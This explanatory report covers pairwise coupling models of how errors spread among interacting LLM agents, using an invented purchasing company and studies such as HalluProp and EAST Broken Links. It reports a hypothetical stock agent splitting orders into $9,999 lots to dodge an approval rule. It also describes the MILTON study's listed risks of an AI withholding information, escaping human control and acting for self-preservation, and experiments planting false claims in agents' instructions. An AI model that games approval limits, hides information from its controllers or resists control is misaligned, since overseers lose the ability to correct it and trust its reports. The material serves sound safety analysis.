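# Pairwise Coupling Models of Failures Among Interacting AI Agents, and Their Limits

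## Agents, links and three meanings of "pairwise"

A pairwise coupling model is a simplified picture of several AI agents working together. An analyst draws a coupling graph with a point for each agent, an arrow wherever one agent's output reaches another, and a number on each arrow for how strongly the sender affects the receiver. Analysts use the graph to estimate how problems in one agent will spread to the others and how likely the whole system is to fail.

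They want such estimates because teams of agents fail in ways that tests of single agents miss. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) classified 3,211 failed runs of language-model teams on tasks from medical questions to coding. Isolated mistakes in the first round mattered less than trouble correcting errors and reaching a decision, and many failures appeared only after the agents had seen each other's answers.

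Coupling graphs have well-known problems with loops of influence, effects that several agents produce only together, and connections that nobody recorded. People disagree about whether the graphs themselves are at fault, and much of the disagreement comes from loose use of the word "pairwise". Safety engineers also have methods that don't start from coupling graphs. They use STPA to analyze hazards as failures of control, and FRAM to look for ordinary variation that combines into harm.

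### Agents and links

An agent is an AI system that takes actions or sends messages in pursuit of a task. Most agents now in use run on a large language model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a model inside a software loop that plans a step, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. The paper defines a multi-agent system as more than one agent, where the agents can affect what each other does or knows. Agents that never interact therefore don't form a multi-agent system. Two running copies of the same agent count as two agents, because each has its own context.

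Reid and colleagues use "link" to mean any channel through which one agent affects another, such as a structured call between programs, a message in plain English, or a file that both agents can read and write. But an analyst can only draw channels that somebody has written down, so in a coupling graph "link" means only a recorded, directed channel that carries one agent's output to another.

The two senses already differ in practice. Reid and colleagues, whose report describes the situation in mid-2026, consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent startups. They found that organisations rarely connected their agents into systems on purpose. The main exception was coding tools that start up several worker agents. But agents that nobody meant to connect could still interact through shared documents, calendars and code.

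### A purchasing department with four agents

Consider an invented company that has handed its weekly ordering to four agents. The Forecaster estimates next week's demand. The Buyer turns the estimate into a proposed order and, once it has clearance, places the order with a supplier. The Auditor gives or refuses that clearance. The Recorder keeps a log, which the Forecaster reads the following week. A human owner sets the rules, such as how large a reserve the Buyer may add to the estimate and when the Auditor should refuse. The owner does not appear as a point in the graph, which contains only the agents and these six links:

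| From | To | What travels along the link |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | Buyer | The demand estimate |
| Forecaster | Auditor | The same estimate, as a yardstick for orders |
| Buyer | Auditor | The proposed order |
| Auditor | Buyer | Approval or refusal |
| Buyer | Recorder | The order as placed |
| Recorder | Forecaster | The log, one week later |

The Auditor has no estimate of its own and checks the Buyer's order against the Forecaster's number, so a bad forecast affects the Buyer twice, once directly and once through an approval based on the same number. No link runs from the Auditor to the Recorder, so the log will include the Auditor's refusal only if the Buyer mentions it.

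### When a failure is emergent

The simplest way for the company to lose money is for one agent to make a mistake. A slightly more complicated way is a chain, in which one agent makes a mistake and the rest pass it on. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar hypothetical case. A forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a bar chart as 105,000. A procurement agent then buys materials for 105,000 units at rush prices, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. The damage is large and spreads through the whole system, but it starts with one agent's error. Testing the forecasting agent on enough bar charts could have revealed the weakness before any other agent was involved.

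Other failures have no seed. The same 2025 report describes another hypothetical case, in which a retail company has one agent that keeps products in stock and another that keeps cash from being tied up in unsold goods. The stock agent raises its orders, and the cash agent delays them. The stock agent marks everything "critical", the cash agent requires the finance chief's approval for any order above $10,000, and the stock agent starts splitting its purchases into lots of $9,999. The company loses its bulk discounts and alternates between too little stock and too much, while both agents meet their own targets. Testing either agent against its own target would therefore not reveal the failure.

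An emergent failure is a harmful outcome of the whole system that nobody can find by examining each agent alone. Published definitions are similar. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for emergent systemic risk: evaluations of single models cannot reveal it, it arises from the structure and dynamics of interaction, and it makes the system less safe, reliable or accountable. The paper is conceptual and leaves experiments to later work. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) gives a stronger definition of emergent behaviour, as behaviour of the whole system that nobody can deduce or explain from the behaviour of its single components.

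That seems too strong, at least if "components" includes a full account of how each agent responds to its inputs. Suppose the Recorder's log contains what the company ordered but not what customers bought. The Forecaster reads the log and mistakes last week's orders for demand. The Buyer adds the small reserve that the owner allows. The Auditor sees that the order fits the estimate, reserve included, and approves it. Next week the log shows a slightly larger order, the Forecaster raises its estimate, and the cycle repeats until the warehouse is full, though customers have bought the same amount throughout. Anyone who knew how the four agents behave and how the company had connected them could have predicted this without running the system. But they could not have found it by testing each agent separately, because each one responds as it should to the input it has.

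Reid and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their 2026 report. A cascade starts from one agent's error. In what they call shared-understanding drift, agents keep adapting to each other until their common picture no longer matches the facts, without any initial error or moment of decision. The distinction between chains and emergent failures is not perfectly sharp, however. Even in the bar-chart case, the harm grew to its final size because no later agent questioned an absurd number, so it was due to the arrangement as much as to the agent that misread the chart.

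### Loops, joint effects and common causes

The ordering spiral is a feedback loop, a closed chain of influence in which an agent's output returns to affect its own later input. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, an online companion to a control engineering textbook, describes two or more systems as being in feedback when each influences the other. The loop is closed when the connections form a cycle and open when something breaks that cycle. The purchasing graph contains three such cycles. The shortest links the Buyer and the Auditor, with proposals going one way and verdicts coming back. A longer one runs from the Forecaster to the Buyer to the Recorder and back to the Forecaster. The longest runs from the Forecaster to the Auditor, then to the Buyer, the Recorder and back to the Forecaster.

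A joint effect is a higher-order interaction, which *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (Pérez-Reche, 2026) defines as a coupling among three or more elements that does not break down into a sum of pairwise contributions. The Auditor, for example, approves an order that fits the estimate and refuses one that is far above or below it. It therefore refuses an oversized order when the estimate is sound, and a normal-sized order when the estimate is inflated. But if the order and the estimate are inflated by the same amount, they fit each other and the Auditor approves the order. The effect of an oversized order on the Auditor therefore depends on what the Forecaster sent.

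Authors count the order of such an effect differently. Pérez-Reche includes the element being influenced, so the joint influence of the Forecaster and the Buyer on the Auditor has order three. Others count only the inputs that act together and would give the same effect order two. The rest of this report uses Pérez-Reche's convention.

Agents can also fail together without influencing each other. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* (2007) gives the example of two pressure-relief valves that both failed to open because a person had set their trigger points too high. It distinguishes this from cascade failure, where one component's breakdown causes another's, as when a stuck valve starves a pump and wrecks it. In the purchasing company, a Forecaster and an Auditor that run on the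 same language model might both misread the same sales figure without exchanging any messages.

### Three things called "pairwise"

"Pairwise" can describe a coupling model's graph, the rule applied to that graph, or the method used to analyse both.

A pairwise drawing records only connections between two agents. Every coupling graph is pairwise in this sense, since each arrow has two ends. The alternative is a hypergraph, in which a single connection can join three or more agents. Some researchers consider the choice of drawing decisive. *What are higher-order networks?* (2021), a review of the field, argues that graphs "only capture dyadic relationships" and that describing group interactions requires going beyond them.

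Peixoto, Peel and colleagues (2026), in *Graphs are maximally expressive for higher-order interactions*, object that this confuses the graph with the rule attached to it. The graph specifies which agents can affect the Auditor, but the modeller chooses the rule for how they do so, and that rule can take account of all the incoming messages at once. The Auditor's comparison of order and estimate is such a rule, and it can be represented with two ordinary arrows.

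A pairwise rule, by contrast, builds the effect on an agent out of separate effects from each neighbour, without regard to which neighbours act together. In the strict version that Peixoto and colleagues write down, the change in agent i is

fᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the state of agent i, and gᵢ is what the agent would do if left alone. Wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link from neighbour j, or zero if there is no link, and hᵢⱼ is an effect that depends only on agents i and j. The rule adds up these effects, and no term contains two neighbours. Peixoto and colleagues regard this sum as the only unambiguously pairwise form. They point out that even the simplest model of infection does not quite qualify, because one sick neighbour is enough to make a person sick, but no single healthy neighbour can guarantee that the person stays well.

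Risk analysts usually work with a looser definition. They calculate a separate effect for each neighbour, then combine the effects by some formula other than a plain sum, such as the noisy-OR, under which an agent fails if at least one of several independent causes succeeds. This can reasonably be called pairwise too, provided the formula is fixed in advance. Otherwise, every rule over a finite set of states would count as pairwise. *Beyond expressiveness in pairwise and higher-order models* (Rommens, Traversa and colleagues, 2026) shows that any such rule can be written as a sum of one contribution per neighbour, passed through a suitable outer function. The sum encodes all the inputs in a single number, and the outer function decodes them and applies their joint effect.

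The drawing and the rule can also differ in the other direction. Peixoto and colleagues imagine three people who meet while one of them holds a banknote. The holder can pass it to either of the others but not to both. Although the meeting has three members, three ordinary links, each with a lowered rate of passing, are enough to describe where the note goes. Rommens and colleagues conclude more generally that neither "the model uses a graph" nor "the interaction is pairwise" entails the other. They disagree with Peixoto and colleagues about what follows. In their view, a graph with an unrestricted rule can imitate a group interaction without being the better description of it.

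*When higher-order interactions matter* (Arenas, Battiston and Gabrielli, 2026) points out that information a modeller removes from the drawing may reappear as complexity in the rule. This happens in coupling graphs of AI agents, where a single number on each arrow can't express a condition such as "only if the order fits the estimate". An analyst who uses only the numbers has therefore adopted a pairwise rule, perhaps without noticing, and will model the Auditor incorrectly. The analyst can fix this by giving the Auditor a better rule and keeping the same arrows.

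The third sense of "pairwise" describes a way of analysing the system link by link. Someone considers each arrow once, in isolation, and asks what could go wrong between its sender and its receiver. For the purchasing company this means six checks, and the ordering spiral would pass all of them. The Recorder receives the true order, and the Forecaster receives an accurate log. The Buyer and the Auditor each receive an estimate that follows sensibly from the log. The Auditor also receives an order within the permitted reserve, and the Buyer receives an approval that complies with the owner's rules.

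Yet every part of that spiral is an ordinary link between two agents, and the drawing contains the whole cycle. A pairwise rule can also reproduce the growth if the analyst applies it every week and feeds each week's result into the next. Analysing links one at a time therefore misses a feedback loop, but a pairwise drawing or a pairwise rule may still capture it. A pairwise rule can fail when the loop also contains a joint effect. While the Buyer's orders fit the estimate, the Auditor approves all of them and has no influence on the spiral. Once an order and an estimate disagree, the Auditor's comparison decides whether that order reaches the log, and a rule that treats the two messages separately will give the wrong answer for the following week.

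## Calculating how an error spreads along links

An analyst who has put numbers on the arrows of a coupling graph still needs a formula to turn them into a forecast. Two models from 2026 use formulas based on the noisy-OR. *Before Agents Speak* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents HalluProp, which estimates, before any agent writes anything, how likely each one is to end up with a wrong answer. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) follows a single false claim through rounds of messages and calculates how many agents will adopt it.

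### The noisy-OR formula

Suppose the Buyer in the purchasing company makes a mistake of its own with probability 0.02, and a bad estimate from the Forecaster misleads it with probability 0.6. When the estimate is bad, the Buyer succeeds only if it neither makes its own mistake nor is misled. The chance of that is 0.98 × 0.4 = 0.392, so the Buyer fails with probability 0.608. The noisy-OR extends this to any number of causes by multiplying the chances of avoiding each one and subtracting the product from 1.

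Henrion (2013), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, states the two assumptions behind the formula. Each cause must be able to produce the effect on its own, and its chance of doing so must not depend on which other causes are present. Under these assumptions, the analyst needs only one number per cause. For an agent with ten senders, that is ten numbers instead of the 1,024 entries in a full table of every combination.

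Henrion compared the noisy-OR formula with the judgment of a plant pathologist, who had estimated the chance of late-season growth in apple trees for all eight combinations of late pruning, late fertilising and a warm autumn. The formula needed only four numbers, one for each of these causes and one for everything else, and it nearly reproduced the eight estimates. For late pruning together with a warm autumn, it gave 0.91, while the pathologist had estimated 0.9.

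### HalluProp: risk before the first message

HalluProp has three inputs: the written role of each agent, the user's question and the graph. A text encoder turns the roles and the question into lists of numbers. From these HalluProp computes agent i's own risk, πᵢ, which tends to be higher when much of the role has little to do with the question. It also computes a transmission probability tⱼᵢ for each link, the chance that an error by sender j leads receiver i into error. This depends on the two roles, on how many links leave the sender and on how many reach the receiver. The final risk of agent i is then

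hᵢ = 1 − (1 − πᵢ) Πⱼ (1 − tⱼᵢ hⱼ)

where the product runs over all agents j with a link to i. Each factor (1 − tⱼᵢ hⱼ) is the chance that sender j does not mislead agent i, either because j is right or because its error doesn't get through. Like any noisy-OR, this is a pairwise rule only in the looser sense.

In a graph without cycles, an analyst can apply the formula to one agent at a time, starting with those that receive no messages. That doesn't work for the Buyer and the Auditor, who write to each other, because each one's risk depends on the other's. HalluProp therefore starts with the agents' own risks, puts them into the right-hand side of the formula, and repeats the calculation with the results. The risks can only rise with each update and never exceed 1, so they converge. Lin and colleagues stop after three updates because more updates hardly changed forecast quality.

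Repeated updating can inflate an agent's estimated risk by counting its own errors again when another agent sends them back. Shrestha, Scarpino and Moore (2015) call this an echo chamber in *A message-passing approach for recurrent-state epidemic models on networks*. Suppose two agents write to each other, each link passes on an error with probability 0.8, and only the first agent makes mistakes of its own, with probability 0.05. The first agent's true risk is 0.05, because the second can only send back an error that the first already had. HalluProp's formula gives 0.080 after three updates and would eventually settle at 0.128. In their own epidemic model, Shrestha and colleagues avoid most of this inflation on the same graph by keeping a separate number for each direction of each link, which leaves out whatever the sender caught from the receiver.

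To train HalluProp, Lin and colleagues first fitted the agents' own risks to records of which agents were wrong before communicating. They then fitted the link probabilities to records of which were wrong afterwards. The questions came from three benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), MATH (competition mathematics) and MedQA (medical board exams). The teams ran on four language models and exchanged messages for three rounds over randomly drawn graphs. Some agents had clear roles, while others had vague, mismatched or misleading ones. An agent counted as hallucinating if its answer disagreed with the reference answer.

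HalluProp reached an average AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 84.6%, with scores from 74.5% for Llama-3-8B on medical questions to 91.5% for GPT-4o on general knowledge. AUROC is the probability that HalluProp gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen agent that went wrong than to a randomly chosen agent that didn't. Guessing scores 50%, and a perfect ranking scores 100%. AUROC does not measure whether the risks are correct as probabilities, since halving every risk would leave the score unchanged.

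The links improved the ranking considerably. When Lin and colleagues set every transmission probability to zero, the average AUROC on GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 84.8% to 66.9%. It fell to 61.2% when they instead kept the links but replaced the estimate of each agent's own risk with a simple measure of similarity between role and question. Since they had deliberately given some agents bad roles, part of HalluProp's success may come from detecting bad role descriptions, which should be rarer in a carefully built team.

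### One false claim, round by round

Xie and colleagues leave out the agents' own risks and begin with a false claim that is already in the system. They write sᵢ(t) for the probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t. An agent adopts a claim by asserting it or relying on it, and mentioning the claim in order to reject it does not count. The probability changes from round to round by the rule

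sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) [1 − Πⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

The first term covers agents that already hold the claim and keep it. The recovery rate δ is the chance that such an agent drops the claim in a given round. The second term covers agents that newly adopt it. The expression in square brackets is the noisy-OR again, with the same transmission rate β on every link. If two senders have adopted the claim and β is 0.5, the receiver adopts it in the next round with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Xie and colleagues also derive a threshold above which a small error grows. This threshold matters mainly where the graph contains feedback loops.

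Researchers estimated β and δ by planting a meaningless codeword in teams of five agents and recording which agents repeated it over five rounds, with 20 trials for each layout.

| Layout | β | δ | Agents with the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star: one hub linked both ways to four others | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some links running back | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
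| Every agent linked to every other | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The close match between the fitted and observed curves is weak evidence for the rule. For each layout, Xie and colleagues used the first round as the starting point and adjusted two numbers to match only four averages. Once every agent in a trial had repeated the codeword, the researchers counted them all as adopters for the remaining rounds, which helps explain why δ is so close to zero. A codeword also contains no claim for agents to doubt, so β measures copying more than belief.

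β is supposed to describe a single link, yet it is two and a half times as high in the chain as in the fully linked team. A likely reason is that each message has less influence when an agent receives four of them. If so, an analyst can't use a β measured in one layout to predict how errors will spread in another.

In a second experiment, Xie and colleagues planted a claim with some content, a plausible but outdated notice about a moved data source. They put it in the standing instructions of the agent where work enters the team. The teams had three or four agents and were built on six popular software frameworks. In five of these (MetaGPT, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and CAMEL), every agent adopted the claim. In LangChain, an average of 89.2% did. The claim spread even though several teams included a reviewer or a quality-control agent. In chains it advanced one agent at a time, while in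 stars it jumped to the workers once the hub had adopted it. However, language models tend to give standing instructions more weight than ordinary messages, so a mistake an agent makes while working might not spread as far.

How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In the two star-shaped frameworks, a claim planted in the hub reached 100% of the team, while one planted in a worker reached only 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. The fitted rule predicts much wider spread from a worker. With β = 0.67 and δ = 0, an error held by one worker in a team of four should reach about 70% of the team after two rounds and 88% after three. Perhaps the hub influences the workers much more than they influence the hub. Or perhaps the worker rarely took up the planted claim in the first place, since in LangGraph a worker acts only when the supervisor calls on it. If the influence is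 lopsided, the problem is the single β. The graph already has a separate arrow for each direction, and each arrow could have its own value.

### Three links in the purchasing company

Both models keep one probability for each agent, and a small example shows what this leaves out. Take only the links from Forecaster to Buyer, Forecaster to Auditor and Buyer to Auditor, which form no cycle. Let the agents' own risks be 0.05 for the Forecaster, 0.02 for the Buyer and 0.01 for the Auditor. An error passes from the Forecaster to the Buyer with probability 0.6, from the Forecaster to the Auditor with probability 0.3, and from the Buyer to the Auditor with probability 0.5. HalluProp's formula then gives these final risks:

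- Forecaster: 0.05
- Buyer: 1 − 0.98 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.0494
- Auditor: 1 − 0.99 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.05) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.0494) = 0.0489

An analyst can get the exact figures by treating a sound forecast and a wrong one as separate cases. If the forecast is wrong, the Buyer fails with probability 0.608. The Auditor then fails with probability 0.6535 if the Buyer has also failed, and 0.307 if it hasn't. If the forecast is sound, the Auditor fails with probability 0.505 if the Buyer has failed and 0.01 otherwise. Weighting the cases by their probabilities gives the bottom row of this table.

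| Forecast | Probability of this case | Buyer wrong | Auditor wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.95 | 0.0200 | 0.0199 | 0.0101 |
| Wrong | 0.05 | 0.6080 | 0.5177 | 0.3973 |
| Overall | 1 | 0.0494 | 0.0448 | 0.0295 |

The formula gives 0.049 for the Auditor, slightly above the exact 0.045. It multiplies the chance of avoiding the Forecaster's error by the chance of avoiding the Buyer's, as if the two were independent. But when the Buyer is wrong, the Forecaster is usually wrong too, so the formula partly counts the same risk twice.

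An error of this size on the cautious side is tolerable. Disease models show a similar pattern. *Some aspects of the Markovian SIRS epidemic on networks* (2019) cites proofs that infections of neighbours are positively correlated in a standard model where people can catch a disease repeatedly, so assuming independence overstates the risk. However, Azizan Ruhi, Ahn and Hassibi (2016) showed in *Analysis of Exact and Approximated Epidemic Models over Complex Networks* that the approximation can also fall below the true probabilities in a model that runs in rounds, much like that of Xie and colleagues.

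The approximation does much worse on failures that happen together. The Buyer and the Auditor are both wrong with probability 0.029. Neither HalluProp nor the rule in *From Spark to Fire* gives a joint risk for pairs of agents, so an analyst with only their results would have to multiply the separate risks. That gives 0.0494 × 0.0489 = 0.0024, about a twelfth of the correct figure (or a thirteenth, using the exact risk for the Auditor). The joint risk should matter most to the company's owner, because the Auditor is there to catch the Buyer's mistakes. Although the Auditor is wrong less than 5% of the time overall, it is wrong about 60% of the time when the Buyer is wrong.

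The graph contains enough information to calculate the exact figures, which come from the same three arrows, the same six numbers and the same noisy-OR for each agent. Srinivas (2013), in *A Generalization of the Noisy-Or Model*, shows how to turn any acyclic graph of this kind into a Bayesian network with the same points and arrows. The network has a table for each point, with its probabilities for every combination of its senders' states, from which one can calculate the chance that particular agents fail together. The analyst loses this information only by reducing each agent to a single probability and multiplying.

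Analysts use this approximation to save computation. Azizan Ruhi and colleagues explain that an exact model of n points, each either healthy or infected, has 2ⁿ states, while the approximation needs only n numbers. For 30 agents, 2ⁿ is more than a billion. But Lin and colleagues tested teams of three to seven agents, and a computer can easily handle the 128 combinations of right and wrong for seven agents. For larger teams, an analyst can simulate the rule thousands of times with random draws and count how often the Buyer and the Auditor fail in the same run.

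### Ranking agents and placing checks

A team's designer often only wants to know which agent is riskiest, and the approximation may be good enough for that. Lin and colleagues tried two ways of acting on HalluProp's ranking. When they cut the outgoing links of the agent with the highest predicted risk, the teams answered 63.6% of questions correctly on average. This was about the same as the 63.5% achieved with GUARDIAN, a method that analyses the agents' actual exchanges. HalluProp took less than a second per question, while GUARDIAN took 53 seconds. When Lin and colleagues instead gave the riskiest agent a new role as a cautious fact-checker, accuracy rose to 67.6%. However, they did not test giving that role to a randomly chosen agent, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the ranking.

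In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how agents respond to errors instead of inferring it from their roles. They ran each question twice, once normally and once with an error inserted, and scored how much each agent's inputs and outputs changed. Agents could reject, revise or adopt what they received. The researchers used these scores to estimate how strongly each agent passes on a change in its input, then combined the estimates along the links. When agents exchanged messages over several rounds, the researchers represented each turn as a separate point, which turned a loop into a chain of known length.

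Their model, REPA, predicted how strongly the final answers would react in various combinations of team, model and inserted error. Its ranking had an average Spearman correlation of 0.84 with the measured one, against 0.47 for a direct regression (1 means the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated). Yu and colleagues also used REPA to choose which agent should receive retrieved documents. Accuracy was on average 19 percentage points higher than without retrieval, with 16% more text processed. REPA adds up the contributions of an agent's senders, so it is pairwise in the strict sense of Peixoto and colleagues. These results suggest that a pairwise rule can be good enough for deciding where to intervene.

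The position of a check can matter as much as its quality. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) models a pipeline in which each agent sees only the previous agent's text. Without verification, 60.7% of false claims survived to the end. A check at the end lowered this only to 58.4%, because the agents in between had rewritten the text and removed the information needed to verify the original claim. Calculating how errors travel can help a designer find an earlier place where a check would still work.

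The numbers on the arrows need not be very precise for such purposes. Henrion shows that in a chain of uncertain causes, a misjudged probability at the start has less and less effect further along. In the purchasing example, raising the Forecaster's own risk by 0.01 raises the Buyer's risk by about 0.006 and the Auditor's by 0.005.

### Where language models break the assumptions

The noisy-OR treats every sender as making a separate attempt to mislead the receiver. If the senders have equal strengths, the first adds the most to the receiver's risk and each further one adds less. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) gave a small language model a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston and told it how many of its ten peers had accepted the claim. The probability that the model agreed stayed low for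 the first few endorsements and then climbed steeply, following an S-shaped curve that no fixed value of β can produce. The number of endorsements needed to make agreement more likely than not also depended on the claim and its source. A plausible claim needed three peers if they were experts, but about nine if they were unreliable.

An even clearer conflict appears in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026). Its agents, which also ran on a small model, decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. An agent shared a post about gun rights with probability 0.82 when one of three accounts had shared it, but with probability at most 0.01 when two of ten had. Under the noisy-OR with fixed strengths, two contacts who shared a post can never have less effect than one. The eight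 contacts who had not shared the post evidently counted against it.

Baumann and Starnini could predict how far posts would spread through networks of 1,000 agents. They measured how an agent responded depending on how many contacts it had and how many had shared the post, then applied those measurements to each agent in the same network. Predictions that ignored the number of contacts were wrong. Including it was enough to correct them here, though experiments with small groups also test whether influence depends on which agents are present together.

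Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their β and δ are fixed summaries that capture differences between roles, tasks and stages of the work only indirectly. HalluProp is more flexible because each link has its own strength, which can vary with the question and the number of links. But it sets these strengths before the conversation starts, so they can't depend on what the agents write.

The noisy-OR also cannot represent correction, because an extra link in HalluProp's formula can never lower the receiver's risk. The formula therefore treats the link from the Auditor to the Buyer only as a source of risk, although the company added the Auditor to prevent mistakes. *From Spark to Fire* includes a recovery rate at which agents drop a false claim, but this rate is the same whether their neighbours believe the claim or dispute it.

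In practice, a receiver can adopt a sender's error or notice and correct it. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) describes controlled tests of a single handoff in which the receiver had enough evidence to find the right answer. Receivers still adopted the specific wrong answer a peer had sent, sometimes while citing the correct evidence in their reasoning.

Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a rule that allows for both. They object that in PropUQ-MAS, another method based on the noisy-OR, a sender's error can only increase the receiver's risk. Their model learns two effects for each exchange, one for when the sender is right and one for when it is wrong, and either effect can raise or lower the receiver's risk. The model weights the two effects by the sender's estimated risk, adds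 the results for all senders to a score for the receiver, and converts the total into a probability.

Averaged over the tests, this raised the AUROC for the final agent by about 5 percentage points over a baseline that used only the receiver's side of the exchange. Results against PropUQ-MAS were more mixed. In a sequential team running on the largest of the three models tested, PropUQ-MAS did better on both mathematics and medical questions when both methods used the model's own token probabilities. The new method also needs the finished messages, so it can't replace a forecast made in advance. But its rule is still pairwise in the looser sense, so a pairwise rule on an ordinary graph can represent correction, even though the noisy-OR can't.

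## Checking links one at a time, and the links nobody recorded

The formulas in HalluProp and *From Spark to Fire* give a probability for each agent, but they don't describe what happens if a particular message never arrives. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, usually figure that out by hand. They draw a network of the system, remove its links one at a time, and write down what would go wrong without each one.

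### Breaking links on paper

One such method is EAST Broken Links. EAST (Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork) describes a system with three networks. The task network shows which activities depend on each other, the social network shows which people, machines and organisations communicate, and the information network shows what they need to know. In *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems*, Stanton and Harvey adapted EAST to find risks. They treat accidents as failures to pass on information, whereas older methods work from lists of human errors. In 1987, for example, the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left harbour and capsized after nobody told the bridge whether its bow doors were closed.

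Stanton and Harvey tried the method on a Royal Navy exercise in which a Hawk jet flies low over the sea to imitate a missile attacking a frigate. They drew seven agents (including the sea) with 19 links, and ten tasks with 12 links. By breaking each of the 31 links, they identified 137 risks. They also found that risk could move around the system, since making the exercise safer for the jet increased the risks to the frigate. For instance, a jet that flies higher imitates a missile less well, so the ship's crew gets worse training.

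McLean, King and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, applied the method to MILTON, a hypothetical government-owned AI with broad, human-like abilities. MILTON manages the roads of one Australian state in about 2050. It controls autonomous vehicles, road signs and surveillance systems, and a team of human specialists monitors it.

The researchers invented MILTON in three online workshops, and six of them then spent two days drawing its networks. The networks contained 33 actors (from police to phone apps), 41 pieces of information, and five high-level tasks made up of 37 sub-tasks. For each link, the researchers listed the information that should travel along it. One analyst then took each link in turn and wrote down what would happen if that information did not arrive. For example, MILTON cannot learn which conditions are causing crashes if it does not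 receive crash data. A second analyst checked the results, and the rest of the team reviewed them.

This produced 363 risks. Many fall into more than one category, so the rows below add up to more than the totals.

| Category | Risks from task links | Risks from links between actors |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 |
| Design | none listed | 26 |
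| Environment | 7 | 14 |
| MILTON removing itself from human control | 11 | 10 |
| Economic performance | 6 | 12 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 |
| MILTON's self-preservation | 1 | 2 |
| All risks | 141 | 222 |

The list includes the risks of losing human control because the team considered that MILTON might deliberately withhold information, for example by not telling its controllers about its plans or by hiding rising crash figures. An analyst can treat this like a technical fault, since in both cases the information does not arrive.

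The number 363 counts entries in a list, and a more detailed network would have produced a longer list, so it doesn't measure danger. Nobody outside the team checked the networks or the risks. McLean and colleagues say they left out contacts between actors other than MILTON, such as those between drivers and the government. This seems inconsistent with their figure of 546 links in the social network, because MILTON could have at most 64 links with the 32 other actors. They also considered only information that fails to arrive, not information that arrives but is false.

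Salmon, Baber and colleagues applied the same method, and one that breaks points instead of links, to an imagined AI system for uncrewed combat aircraft. They sorted the risks into five groups: poor performance, misaligned goals, superintelligence, too much control, and the weakening of human abilities. They concluded that existing design processes could handle most of the performance risks, but that conventional safety management had never dealt with misaligned goals or superintelligence.

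### Following a failure to the next task

Broken Links shows the analyst what happens when one link is lost. Dallat, Salmon and Goode designed the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System, or Net-HARMS, to follow failures one step further. According to Hutchinson's summary of *Identifying risks and emergent risks across sociotechnical systems*, the analyst first breaks the work down into a hierarchy of tasks. The analyst then checks each task against a list of ways it could fail, such as being late or incomplete, and can rate each risk and propose controls. Next, the analyst draws a network of the tasks and considers what new failures each risk would cause in linked tasks. Dallat and colleagues call these emergent risks.

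In the purchasing company, a late estimate from the Forecaster would be an ordinary task risk. The emergent risk would be that the Buyer, having no new estimate, uses the old one to place an order. This is a weaker sense of "emergent" than the one in the definition of an emergent failure, because the problem still starts with one task going wrong.

Dallat and colleagues applied Net-HARMS to a five-day camping and rafting programme and compared the risks they found with accident data from the same field. The method identified almost all the risks involved in the accidents. How encouraging this is depends on how many of the other risks were realistic, since a long enough list would contain most of what later goes wrong. The result may also depend on who does the analysis. In a later test by Dallat, Salmon and Goode, *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management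 System*, the method did well when the researchers pooled several people's analyses.

### Two links in the purchasing company

The Forecaster sends its estimate to both the Buyer and the Auditor. Suppose last week's estimate was 1,000 units, demand has since halved, and this week's estimate is 500. Suppose also that an agent uses its last estimate if it doesn't receive a new one.

| Broken link | Buyer orders | Auditor compares the order with | Result |
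|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster to Buyer | 1,000 | 500 | Refusal |
| Forecaster to Auditor | 500 | 1,000 | Refusal |
| Both | 1,000 | 1,000 | Approval of twice the stock needed |

An analyst who breaks one link at a time will find only the failures in the first two rows. Both cause a delay that somebody would notice, and the Auditor seems to protect the company against a missing estimate. The failure in the last row is much worse, because the company buys too much and gets no warning. It is also quite likely, since a crash of the Forecaster would stop both messages at once.

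The drawing contains both arrows, and a rule that compares the order with the estimate would give the right result for all three rows. The limit is in the procedure, which never breaks two links together. Stanton and Harvey name simultaneous breaks as a subject for future research, but the number of pairs to test grows quickly. The six links in the purchasing graph form 15 pairs, the 31 links in the Hawk study form 465, and 546 links would form almost 149,000. A computer could try them all if the graph had a rule for each agent, but a team writing down the consequences by hand could not.

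Breaking links would also miss the ordering spiral, however many the analyst broke at once, because in the spiral every message arrives.

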